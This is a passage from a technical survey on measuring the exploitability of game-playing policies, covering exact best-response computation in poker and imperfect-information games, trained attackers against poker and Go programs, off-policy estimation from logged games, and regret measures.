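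Calling is better when $b$ exceeds 1/3. Player 2 also wins 1 whenever player 1 checks with Low, which adds $(1-b)/2$ in either case. Adding this and reversing the sign gives player 1's payoff, which is $(1-b)/2$ if player 2 calls and $b$ if player 2 folds. Player 1 is guaranteed only the smaller of the two:

$$V^{\pi,*} = \min\left\{ b,\ \tfrac{1-b}{2} \right\}.$$

This is largest at $b = 1/3$, where it equals 1/3.

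Computing player 1's best response confirms that 1/3 is the value of the game. Suppose player 2 calls with probability $c$. With High, player 1 should bet, because betting earns $1 + c$ and checking earns 1. With Low, a bluff earns $1 - 3c$ and a check loses 1, so bluffing is better when $c < 2/3$. At $c = 2/3$, player 1's best response earns 1/3, so no policy for player 1 can guarantee more.

A player 1 who bluffs half the time is therefore guaranteed 1/4 and has an exploitability of $1/3 - 1/4 = 1/12$. A player 1 who never bluffs has an exploitability of 1/3, because player 2 can fold to every bet, and player 1 then wins only the ante with High hands.

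A program that maximised separately at each position would wrongly have player 2 fold against High and call against Low, which is impossible without seeing player 1's card. Player 1 would then appear to earn $-b/2$. The last column below shows the resulting incorrect exploitability.

| Bluffing probability $b$ | Player 1's payoff if player 2 calls | If player 2 folds | Exploitability | Exploitability with the mistake |
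|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 7/12 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 |

With the mistake, the optimal policy looks worse than the one that never bluffs. The error can never go the other way, since a sum of separate maxima is at least as large as the maximum of the sum:

$$\sum_{h \in I} \max_a W(ha) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_{h \in I} W(ha).$$

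The two agree at $b = 0$ because a bet then always means High, and player 2 has nothing left to guess.

### Limit hold'em in a day

The tree walk visits each position once, which takes too long in large games. Two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which all bets have fixed sizes, has $9.17 \times 10^{17}$ positions. Johanson and colleagues estimated in 2011 that visiting them all would take ten years at three billion positions per second. Their program uses four changes to the method to compute the same answer faster.

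The most important change is to walk the tree of public states instead of the full game tree. A public state consists of everything both players know, which in poker means the bets and the shared cards. The public tree is far smaller because it does not branch on the private cards. In the bluffing game, for example, it contains only the checks, bets, calls and folds, and the High and Low branches merge.

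At each public state, the program handles all the private hands together. It passes down a list of the fixed player's reach probabilities, one for each hand that player might hold, and passes back a list of values, one for each of the responder's hands. Where the responder moves, the program takes the maximum separately for each of the responder's hands, which is still once per information set. This saves time because the program looks up the fixed policy less often. The fixed player can't see the responder's cards, so the same reach probabilities apply to every hand the responder might hold. Hold'em has up to 1,326 such hands in each public state, so one lookup replaces as many as 1,326. That matters when a policy takes up many gigabytes and is stored on disk. The team estimated that this change alone made the computation about 110 times faster.

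The second change speeds up the comparison of hands at the end of the game. With five shared cards on the table, each player can hold any of 1,081 pairs from the remaining 47 cards, so comparing every hand with every other takes more than a million steps. The program instead sorts the hands by strength and moves up the list once, tracking the total probabilities of weaker, equal and stronger opposing hands.

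The two players can't hold the same card, so for each of the responder's hands, the program subtracts the opposing hands that contain its first card and those that contain its second. This subtracts the hand with both cards twice, so the program adds it back once. The result is exactly what the full comparison would give, and this step runs 7.7 times faster. The program sorts the hands only once for each set of shared cards, whatever the betting was.

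The third reduction in computation comes from the symmetry between suits. Before any shared cards appear, a two of hearts is worth the same as a two of spades. The program examines one deal from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies its value by the size of the group, which makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. This is valid only if the policy under test also treats equivalent deals alike, so it would not work for a neural network that played hearts slightly differently from spades.

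Finally, the program can solve branches of the public tree in parallel, since each branch can be solved separately given the fixed player's reach probabilities at its top. Johanson and colleagues split the tree at the flop, when the first three shared cards appear. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and suit symmetries leave 1,755 distinct flops, which makes 12,285 branches for each seat and 24,570 in all. Each branch took about 4.5 minutes to solve, for a total of 76 CPU-days. On 72 processors, this took just over a day, and combining the results took less than a minute.

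Some simple policies provide a check on the program. An agent that always folds loses half a big blind in one seat and a whole one in the other, so its exploitability must be 750 mb/g. For an agent that always raises, the program computed 3,697.69 mb/g, which matched a figure a poker forum member had worked out independently in 2007. The team then used about ten CPU-years to evaluate more than three dozen policies, including entries from the annual computer poker competition.

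### The sequence form

Newer software often represents the game in sequence form, which gives each player one number for each sequence of their own actions, equal to the product of the probabilities of those actions. Ganzfried uses it to avoid listing complete plans. The first player in Kuhn poker has 64 plans but only 13 sequences, including the empty sequence for not having acted yet.

In the bluffing game, player 1's sequence weights are 1 for betting High, 0 for checking High, $b$ for betting Low and $1-b$ for checking Low. Each entry of the payoff matrix is player 1's payoff multiplied by the probability of the deal.

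| Player 1's sequence | Player 2 has not acted | Player 2 calls | Player 2 folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, bet | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| High, check | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Low, bet | 0 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Low, check | −1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If $x$ and $y$ now stand for the two lists of weights and $M$ for this matrix, the expected payoff is $x^\top M y$, as in an ordinary matrix game. Multiplying player 1's weights by the matrix gives $-(1-b)/2$, $1-b$ and $(1+b)/2$ for the three columns. The first number applies whatever player 2 does, and player 2 chooses the smaller of the other two, as in the tree walk.

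The weights of the actions at each information set must add up to the weight of the sequence that leads there. Finding a best response therefore means optimising a linear function under these linear constraints, which Li and colleagues do with linear programming. A single pass that starts from the last information sets and keeps the best action at each one also finds the exact optimum, without a general-purpose solver and in time proportional to the number of information sets.

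### exp-a-spiel and OpenSpiel

Rudolph and colleagues built their library, exp-a-spiel, around this representation. It covers five games with millions of information sets: one version of liar's dice and two versions each of phantom tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Dark Hex. In the "abrupt" versions, a player who tries to take an occupied cell loses the turn instead of choosing again.

The library first converts both policies to lists of sequence weights, $x$ and $y$. It then computes $My$, which contains the payoff of each of the first player's sequences against $y$, and does the same for the second player. Finally, it runs the single pass for each player and adds the results. The second step takes almost all the time. The matrix is too large to store, so the library generates entries as it needs them. In the board games, it divides this work among processor threads according to the 81 possible combinations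 of the first two moves. In liar's dice, all bids are public and all the chance events come at the start, so the library can process every public state in one efficient pass, much as the 2011 program did for poker.

A calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds, depending on the game and the machine. Rudolph and colleagues compared the library's speed with OpenSpiel's on a 24-core computer with 256 GB of memory.

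| Game | Positions | Information sets | exp-a-spiel | OpenSpiel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice, two five-sided dice each | 236 million | 15.7 million | 11 s | out of memory |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 19.9 billion | 6.0 million | 27 s | out of memory |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 27.1 billion | 23.3 million | 27 s | out of memory |
| 3×3 Dark Hex | 19.1 billion | 6.1 million | 47 s | out of memory |
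| Abrupt 3×3 Dark Hex | 29.3 billion | 27.3 million | 47 s | out of memory |

OpenSpiel took 527 seconds and exp-a-spiel took 0.45 seconds on a smaller version of liar's dice, in which each player has two four-sided dice. exp-a-spiel's speed made it practical for Rudolph and colleagues to compare learning algorithms over thousands of training runs.

OpenSpiel is the more general tool, supporting both sequential and simultaneous-move games. Its exploitability code is written in C++ and can be called from Python. OpenSpiel's *Available algorithms* classifies the best-response calculation as tabular, meaning it handles every information set individually. This works well for Leduc poker, which has 936 information sets. Caen and colleagues used OpenSpiel to compute a near-equilibrium policy for Leduc, running the solver for a million iterations until exploitability fell below $10^{-6}$, an error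 that random play against sample opponents could hardly detect.

Exact best responses also bound the value of a game. In phantom tic-tac-toe, one of the equilibrium solvers in exp-a-spiel reached an exploitability of 0.0004 after 512 iterations. This figure is half the duality gap, so the two best-response payoffs are about 0.0008 apart, and the value of the game lies between them.

3×3 Dark Hex allows a shortcut. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic policy for the first player that won every time against a uniformly random opponent, for an expected payoff of exactly 1. A random opponent plays every possible line with positive probability, so the average would be below 1 if any line could beat the policy. The policy therefore wins against every opponent. This shortcut works only because 1 is the highest payoff in the game. From an average of 0.9 against a random opponent, we could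 infer almost nothing about the worst case.

### From a network to a policy table

All of these programs need the fixed player's action probabilities at every information set. A neural network doesn't store these probabilities, so researchers have to compute them by running it on each information set. Yu and colleagues built tables of the probabilities for abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe and abrupt Dark Hex, the two largest games they evaluated exactly, and passed the tables to exp-a-spiel. For Kuhn and Leduc poker, they wrapped the network in code that OpenSpiel calls to get the probabilities.

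Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, describe the procedure for a network with memory. Their system learns a model of the game and trains partly on play simulated in that model. For each information set, they feed the network the player's observations and actions up to that point, in order, and record the action probabilities. They then compute best responses in the real game rather than the learned model, because errors in the model could hide the policy's weaknesses or create false ones. The resulting exploitability is exact for the extracted table, apart from rounding in the network's output.

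Several details can change the result:

- **Illegal actions.** A network usually gives a score to every action in the game, including ones that the rules forbid at that moment. The extraction has to remove the forbidden actions and rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1.
- **Sampling.** The table should contain the probabilities with which the agent really plays. In rock-paper-scissors, a network that outputs 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 has an exploitability of 0.01. If the extraction keeps only the likeliest action, the policy becomes "always rock" and the exploitability jumps to 1.
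- **Simultaneous moves.** Holeček and Lisý treat these like the tree for rock-paper-scissors, in which one player moves first but the other can't see the move. A responder who could see it would win every round.
- **Rules.** Training and evaluation must use the same version of the game. Holeček and Lisý used exp-a-spiel for phantom tic-tac-toe because its version matched theirs, down to a ban on trying a cell that the player already knows is occupied.

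A network's input may contain less information than the player's information set. In abrupt Dark Hex, the networks of Yu and colleagues receive nine numbers, one for each cell, marking the cell as the player's own, a known opposing stone or unknown. That allows at most $3^9 = 19{,}683$ different inputs, while the game has about 27 million information sets. The table is still well defined, but many of its entries are identical. The best responder can use the full history, so any weakness caused by the missing information counts towards the exploitability.

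Mixtures of policies need more care. Some learning methods store many policies, and the final agent draws one at the start of each game and follows it to the end. Averaging the stored tables entry by entry gives the wrong policy. Suppose the agent is equally likely to draw either of two policies. One opens with left and then always bets. The other opens with right, but its table happens to say "never bet" after left. An opponent who sees left can only be facing the first policy, so the agent always bets there, whereas the simple average says it bets half the time. The correct entry weights each policy by how likely its own actions were to lead to that point:

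$$\bar\pi(a \mid I) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, x_k(I)\, \pi_k(a \mid I)}{\sum_k w_k\, x_k(I)},$$

where $w_k$ is the probability of drawing policy $k$ and $x_k(I)$ is the product of that policy's own action probabilities on the way to $I$. This amounts to averaging in the sequence form, which is how Rudolph and colleagues describe the average policy in fictitious play.

### Agents that search or adapt

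Many strong game-playing programs choose moves by searching during the game, so their policy exists only at the positions they have faced. Some of these policies can still be turned into tables. Schmid does this with continual re-solving, a poker technique that solves the next part of the game afresh at every decision. The method is stateless, meaning it keeps no memory of earlier searches, so running it at every public state produces an ordinary table. Each search covers every hand the player could hold, so it fills in many entries at once. Schmid computed exploitability this way for Leduc poker and a small chase game on a graph. In a large game, searching at every public state would take far too long.

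If a search uses random sampling, two runs at the same position may return different actions. The agent's true policy at that position is the average over all possible runs, so a table built from one run per position describes a slightly different agent.

An agent that learns from one game to the next has no single table, so Johanson and colleagues limit their method to static policies. A researcher can freeze such an agent and compute the exploitability of the frozen copy, but the result is weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an opponent who kept exploiting it. Holeček and Lisý exclude one competing system from their comparison for a similar reason. Its model depends on a numerical description of the opponent, which must start from random values when the opponent is new, so there is no fixed policy pair for which to compute NashConv.

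The size of the table ultimately limits this method. A small network can easily fill in 27 million entries. But Yu and colleagues also tested their method on full-size liar's dice with five dice each, 10×10 Battleship, and no-limit hold'em with 16 possible actions, which each have more than $10^{20}$ information sets. Filling a table that large would take over 3,000 years at a billion entries per second, so for these games they trained an opponent to look for weaknesses instead.

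## Estimating exploitability in games too large to search

When researchers can't compute an exact best response, they build the strongest attacker they can and measure how much it wins against the policy. Those winnings give a lower bound on exploitability. Researchers have used this method to find severe weaknesses in leading poker programs and in Go programs that play far better than any human.

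### Why an attacker's winnings are a lower bound

Let $\nu'$ be any legal policy for the second player. A best response costs $\pi$ at least as much as $\nu'$ does, so $V^{\pi,*} \le V^{\pi,\nu'}$ and therefore

$$V^* - V^{\pi,\nu'} \;\le\; V^* - V^{\pi,*} \;=\; \mathrm{expl}_1(\pi).$$

The attacker can choose its actions by any method, even one based on crude rules or false assumptions, provided it sees only what a player in its seat would see. It may know the policy it faces, as a best responder does, but not the opponent's cards.

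The baseline is the value of the game, which is easy to forget. In phantom tic-tac-toe, worth about 0.67 to the first player, an attacker who sits first and averages 0.5 has shown no weakness, since a perfect second player would concede more than that. When the value is unknown, attacking both seats removes it. If $\pi'$ attacks $\nu$ and $\nu'$ attacks $\pi$, then

$$V^{\pi',\nu} - V^{\pi,\nu'} \;\le\; V^{*,\nu} - V^{\pi,*},$$

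so the attackers' combined winnings are a lower bound on the duality gap. If the left side is negative, the attack has added nothing, because the gap is never below zero anyway.

An attacker's winnings give only a lower bound on a policy's exploitability, so a policy that a weak attacker can't beat may still be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, an attacker who always plays rock breaks even against an opponent who always plays rock, although that opponent's exploitability is 1. Showing that a policy is safe requires an upper bound on its exploitability, which some learning algorithms can derive from confidence intervals. Lower bounds also can't rank two policies. If attackers win 3 points a game from one policy and 4 from another, the first may still be more exploitable.

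The inequality holds for an attacker's true expected winnings, but an experiment measures an average over a finite number of games. The lower end of a confidence interval is therefore a safe figure to report, unless a researcher tries several attackers and reports the best score. Suppose ten attackers all break even against a poker program in the long run, and each score has a standard error of 50 mbb/g. The highest of the ten scores will average about 77 mbb/g, so even an unexploitable policy will look exploitable. Choosing the attacker on one set of games and scoring it on new ones avoids this bias. The same applies to choosing the best checkpoint from a single attacker's training.

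### Local best response in poker

No-limit Texas hold'em lets players bet any number of their chips, and the version used in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has more than $10^{160}$ decision points. For years, researchers could compare programs for this game only by playing them against each other. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced local best response, an attacker that takes little computation. It requires the probability that the program under test will take each action with each hand it might hold.

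The attacker keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 possible private hands, starting with equal weight on every hand that doesn't conflict with its own cards. Each time the program takes an action $a$, the attacker applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each hand $h$ by the chance that the program would take action $a$ with $h$, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

To choose its own action, the attacker looks one move ahead and assumes that both players will check or call from then on. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount needed to call, and $w$ the probability of having the better hand at the end, averaged over the opponent's possible hands and the cards still to come. Folding counts as 0, and calling is worth

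$$wP - (1-w)c.$$

For a raise of $a$ chips, the attacker also works out the probability $f$ that the program folds, and the new winning probability $w'$ against the hands that don't fold. The raise is then worth

$$fP + (1-f)\big[\,w'(P+a) - (1-w')(c+a)\,\big].$$

The attacker takes the action with the highest value.

Suppose all the cards have been dealt and the program has just bet 5, making the pot 15. Before the bet, the program's hand was strong with probability 1/4 and weak with probability 3/4. It bets every strong hand and a third of its weak ones, so strong and weak hands are now equally likely. The attacker holds a hand that beats only the weak ones. Calling is worth $\tfrac12(15) - \tfrac12(5) = 5$. If the program would fold all its weak hands to a raise of 10, raising is worth $\tfrac12(15) - \tfrac12(15) = 0$, so the attacker calls.

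These estimates are often wrong, because real hands don't end in a string of checks. The lower bound still holds because the attacker uses the estimates only to choose its actions. Its score is the number of chips it wins in real hands, and no legal strategy can win more on average than a best response.

Lisý and Bowling first tested local best response against a program that always calls. With stacks of 200 big blinds, the best response to this program is to wait for the last card and go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. That happens in half of the hands, and the all-in bet wins three-quarters of the time, for an average profit of $\tfrac12 \times (\tfrac34 - \tfrac14) \times 200 = 50$ big blinds per hand. Local best response won 34 when it could bet from the start, because it went all-in as soon as it was ahead and later cards sometimes put it behind. When it had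 to check or call through the first two of the four betting rounds, it won 49. When it could only fold or call, it won nothing.

The main experiments covered four competition programs: two versions of the University of Alberta's Hyperborean, and Slumbot and Act1, which came second and third in 2016. All four had solved a smaller version of poker that groups similar hands and allows only a few bet sizes. During play, they translated the real situation into that smaller game. A fifth program distinguished every hand but had solved a game that allowed only folding, calling, betting the size of the pot and going all-in. It played a slightly smaller game, with stacks of 100 big blinds. The table gives the attacker's winnings in mbb/g, with 95% margins of error between 37 and 152.

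| Attacker's options | Rounds in which it used them | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 | Program with no card grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold, call | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Fold, call, pot-sized bet, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| Fold, call, 56 bet sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

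Even at the lower end of the confidence interval, each of the four competition programs lost more than 3,180 mbb/g to its most successful attacker, while folding every hand loses only 750. Yet the top three programs of 2016 had finished within 24 mbb/g of each other in their matches. Lisý and Bowling reported the best of several attack settings for each program, which introduces the selection problem described above. It can't have mattered much here, because the margins of error are far smaller than the gap between these losses and 750.

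Most of the programs' losses seem to come from grouping cards. Their abstractions nearly always include pot-sized and all-in bets, so they have to translate few or none of the bets made by an attacker who uses only those sizes. Such an attacker still won between 2,597 and 4,040 mbb/g.

Act1 appeared to be the least exploitable of the four, although Slumbot had beaten it in the competition. This ranking is only suggestive, because a better attacker might win more from Act1 than from Slumbot.

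The fifth program shows how badly the method can fail. When Lisý and Bowling limited the attacker to the program's own four actions, local best response lost 536 mbb/g, while a full best response won 90. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the program was very strong. With 56 bet sizes, local best response won 2,403, since the program had no good answer to bets it wasn't prepared for. Translating unfamiliar bets by randomising between the nearest prepared sizes reduced this only to 1,981.

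### Attackers that learn

The assumption in local best response that everyone checks to the end makes sense only in poker. ISMCTS-BR, also called approximate best response, keeps the basic idea of local best response but replaces the one-move look-ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and explores the promising ones most. It also replaces the checking assumption with a neural network that learns from experience how good each position is. Like local best response, it uses the fixed policy it is attacking. It was compared with exact best responses in small games before it was applied to large ones.

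One of its targets was a private replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) quotes the attack's win rates as 90% when the replica chose moves without searching and 65% when it searched 800 positions per move. The paper estimates that the 800-position version plays at least as well as a top-200 professional.

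A simpler approach is to skip the search, freeze the policy and train an attacker against it with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Ding, Su and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies*, did this for six two-player video games. Their attackers used a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to predict the future reward of each action. The attackers beat policies from several established training methods but did much worse against policies trained with the team's own method. These results are good evidence that the beaten policies are exploitable, but the team's policies may still have weaknesses that DQN attackers with this amount of training didn't find.

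Training an attacker remains the standard way to estimate exploitability in large games with hidden information. Yu and colleagues trained an attacker for 10,000 updates against each policy they had learned for liar's dice, Battleship and no-limit hold'em. The policies themselves had trained for up to 250,000 updates. The attackers used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), with the same network design and training budget against every method. As a check, Yu and colleagues also played 1,024 games between their method's final policy and each competitor's, and the methods ranked in broadly the same order as in the attacks.

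Giving every attacker the same budget doesn't make the lower bounds equally tight, so the comparison can still be unfair. Yu and colleagues' method is a small modification of PPO, so its training may already have removed the weaknesses that a PPO attacker finds most easily. Wang and colleagues similarly expect that programs trained by self-play tend to find and fix their own easy exploits. A different kind of attacker would be a more demanding test of Yu and colleagues' method.

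In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) trained attackers against Solly, their program for a reduced version of the bluffing game Liar's Poker. Each attacker trained for a million steps in one seat. In the two-player game, the attackers won 56% of 1,000 hands, or 0.12 units per hand with a standard error of 0.03. Elite human players had won 0.04 units per hand against Solly over 100 hands, with a standard error of 0.10. The attackers therefore exposed a weakness that the human matches were far too short to detect.

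Dewey and colleagues also attacked copies of Solly saved at different stages of its training. In the three-player game, an attacker facing two copies won about 1 unit per round from an early version and about 0.25 from later ones. This drop is a useful sign of progress, but a low score doesn't carry the same guarantee with three players as it would with two. An attacker with a network four times as wide and a larger training batch won no more. This makes it less likely that the original attacker's network was too small, but the learning algorithm could still have missed a better strategy.

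A single number from such an experiment is hard to interpret without some details of the attack:

- The training budget, preferably as a share of what the policy itself received. A low score after a short attack means very little.
- The number of random seeds, and what they vary. Averaging over separately trained policies describes a training method. For one fixed policy, the strongest attacker gives the tightest bound, provided its score comes from fresh games.
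- The attacker's access to the policy. Some attackers only play games against it, while local best response also reads its action probabilities.
- The learning curve. If the attacker is still improving when training stops, a longer attack would probably win more. A flat curve is more ambiguous, because the attacker may simply be stuck.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

The most striking results come from Wang and colleagues' attacks on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go has roughly $10^{172}$ possible states, too many to compute an exact best response. It also has no hidden information that could explain the failures they found.

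The attacker learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights. During search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a program in self-play uses its own network for both players. The attacker started from random weights and would have lost every game against the full-strength program, so it first trained against early versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. The team then gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

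The first attacker, trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It exploited a quirk of the scoring rules. KataGo would pass, predicting a win, while a few of the attacker's stray stones still prevented KataGo's largest area from counting. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues patched KataGo so that it could no longer pass too early, and this attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched version.

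They then trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures it. KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the last move before it. The attack also works on the unpatched program. With 4,096 search steps per move, more than KataGo needs to outplay any human, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million steps per move, which would take over an hour on a powerful home computer, it lost 72% of 50 games (95% confidence interval about 58% to 84%).

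The attacker loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Matches between strong players would never have revealed KataGo's weakness, and nobody appears to have exploited it in the roughly three years that KataGo had been public. One member of the team, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

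Go results are usually reported as win rates, which must be converted to payoffs before they can be used to bound exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attacker with win rate $p$ earns $2p - 1$ per game. Over equal numbers of games with each colour, this is a lower bound on half the duality gap, a quantity that can't exceed 1. An attacker must therefore win more than half its games to give a bound above zero. A win rate of 45% doesn't improve the bound, even if the victim loses in strange ways, because a copy of the victim would win half its games.

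In December 2022, KataGo's developers began defending against the ring attack by playing 0.08% of its training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against a network from May 2023. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and two defences of their own. The first defence alternated between training the attacker and the defender for nine rounds. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table combines results from both teams, including one from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

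| Defence | Victim's search steps per move | Attacker's win rate | Lower bound on half the duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 0.44 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 0 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 0.30 |
| The same, to December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 0 |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 0.12 |
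| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% | 0.62 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | 0 |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 0.56 |

The bounds ignore sampling error, which matters most for the 56% result because it is close to one half. More search makes each program harder to beat, but it also makes the program a different policy with its own exploitability.

All three defences made attacks harder or more resource-intensive, but none removed the weakness. A bound of 0 in the table means only that the attackers tested lost more games than they won, so it can hide a weakness that a better attacker would find. In the nine rounds run by Tseng and colleagues, the defenders from rounds five, six and eight looked robust because the attackers trained against them did rather poorly. The attacker from the final round then beat all three defenders, even when they searched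 deeply. The earlier attackers had apparently got stuck in training.

Two attacks on the final defender provide another example. One attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps per move. At 4,096 steps its win rate fell to 4%, and further training didn't help. The other attacker, trained with 26% of the defender's computation, won 42% of games at 65,536 steps. Someone who ran only the first attack would have greatly overestimated how much the extra search protected the defender.

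The new attacks were mostly variations on the ring, with different shapes inside it. People find these differences minor, but each defender had learned to handle only the variations it had seen. An unrelated attack got the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a way that revived a dead group. It won 91% of games at 512 search steps. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the ring weakness, since changing the type of network didn't remove it. They find that defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute, and suggest that training against a much larger variety of attacks might eventually work.

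### Estimating exploitability from logged games

Sometimes a researcher has only a record of past games and can't play new ones. *Off-Policy Exploitability-Evaluation in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Abe and Kaneko, 2021) estimates the duality gap of a policy pair from games that other policies played. This is harder than estimating how the two policies would do against each other, because the gap depends on best responses that may never appear in the record.

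The basic tool is importance sampling, which gives more weight to logged games that the policies of interest would have been more likely to produce. Suppose the logged policies were $\pi^b$ and $\nu^b$, and the aim is to estimate $V^{\pi,\nu}$. The weight of a game up to step $h$ is

$$\rho_h = \prod_{k=1}^{h} \frac{\pi_k(a_k \mid s_k)\,\nu_k(b_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_k^b(a_k \mid s_k)\,\nu_k^b(b_k \mid s_k)}.$$

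If the logged policies are known, multiplying each reward by its weight and averaging over the games gives an unbiased estimate, but the weights can become enormous. If a logged player chose paper one time in ten, each of those rounds must count ten times when evaluating a policy that always plays paper. For ten rounds of paper in a row, the weight is ten billion, and only one logged game in ten billion would contain that sequence.

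An alternative is to fit a model of the game to the record and compute payoffs from the model, but then any error in the model goes straight into the answer. Abe and Kaneko combine the two in a "doubly robust" estimator. With $\hat Q$ and $\hat V$ for the model's predictions and $\rho_0 = 1$, each logged game contributes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big[\rho_h\big(r_h - \hat Q_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)\big) + \rho_{h-1}\hat V_h(s_h)\Big].$$

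The second term is the model's forecast, and the first uses the logged rewards to correct its errors. Errors in the model and in the weights partly cancel, so neither has to be very accurate. A second version replaces the product of ratios with a single ratio, which compares how often each state and pair of actions would occur under the two sets of policies. This avoids multiplying the weight by another ratio at every step.

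To estimate the gap, they search for the policy $\pi'$ with the highest estimated payoff against $\nu$, and for the $\nu'$ that leaves $\pi$ with the lowest. The search covers chosen classes of policies, written $\Pi$ for both players together. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, and for a large enough number of games $n$, the error is at most

$$C\left(\kappa(\Pi) + \sqrt{\log(1/\delta)}\right)\sqrt{\Upsilon^*/n}.$$

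Here $\kappa(\Pi)$ measures how varied the policies in the class are, $\Upsilon^*$ reflects how noisy the estimator is, and $C$ is a constant. Quadrupling the number of games halves the bound. The $\kappa(\Pi)$ term accounts for the error introduced by choosing the best of many noisy estimates, which also arises when a researcher picks the best of ten attackers.

Unlike an attacker's expected winnings, this estimate can be too high as well as too low. The theorem also gives no numerical values for $C$ or the number of games needed, so it describes how fast the error shrinks but doesn't provide a margin of error for a particular record. The error is relative to the best responses within $\Pi$, so if the true best response lies outside $\Pi$, the method will underestimate the gap however much data there is.

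The strongest assumption is overlap, which requires the ratios in the weights to stay below a fixed limit for every policy the search considers. The logged players must therefore have tried every action that a best response might need, and reasonably often. Rewards must also be bounded, and the fitted model must approach the true game as the record grows. The ring attack on KataGo shows how demanding overlap is. A record of ordinary games between strong players would contain few or no examples of the attack, and reweighting cannot recover the payoff of a strategy that nobody tried.

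Abe and Kaneko tested the estimators on very small games in which the logged policies were known. With 1,000 logged games of ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the doubly robust estimate had an error of almost zero, compared with 0.044 for plain importance sampling. In a two-round version with payoffs that depend on the first result, its error was 4.33, compared with 15.5 for importance sampling. With 250 games of the two-round version, the doubly robust estimate had an error of 8.98, which was worse than the 7.07 for the fitted model alone.

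## Why the duality gap behaves like regret

Researchers use best responses and trained attackers to measure one policy pair at a time. A learning algorithm produces a long sequence of pairs, which researchers usually judge by its regret, the payoff some benchmark would have earned minus the payoff the player earned. Several benchmarks make sense when the player faces an opponent, and each gives a different kind of regret.

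### Three benchmarks

Suppose two players play a matrix game for $T$ rounds and use policies $x_t$ and $y_t$ in round $t$. The first player's external regret is

$$R_1 = \max_x \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{x,y_t} - V^{x_t,y_t}\right],$$

their Nash regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^* - V^{x_t,y_t}\right],$$

and the total duality gap of the pair is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[V^{*,y_t} - V^{x_t,*}\right].$$

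The same formulas apply to Markov games, with $K$ episodes in place of $T$ rounds.

| Measure | Benchmark | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|
| External regret | The single fixed policy that would have earned most against the opponent's actual play | Yes |
| Nash regret | The value of the game in every round | Yes |
| Total duality gap | A new best response in every round, for both players | No |

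Nash regret, external regret and the total duality gap can differ greatly. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the first player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the second player tosses a fair coin before each of 10,000 rounds and commits to whatever comes up, while the first player always plays heads or tails with equal probability. The first player's expected payoff is 0 in every round, which is the value of the game, so the Nash regret is 0. The external regret is what the first player would have earned by always showing whichever side the second player's tosses produced more often. This equals the difference between the numbers of heads and tails tossed, which averages about 80. The total duality gap is 10,000, because a first player who knew each toss could have won every round.

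Here the first player has played perfectly. The 80 comes from unpredictable luck, and the 10,000 comes entirely from the second player's commitments. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) proves more generally that in any two-by-two game whose only equilibrium mixes all the actions, some opponent can force external regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ even on a player who knows the whole payoff matrix. In the same games, a player who starts without knowing the matrix can keep Nash regret to order $\log T$.

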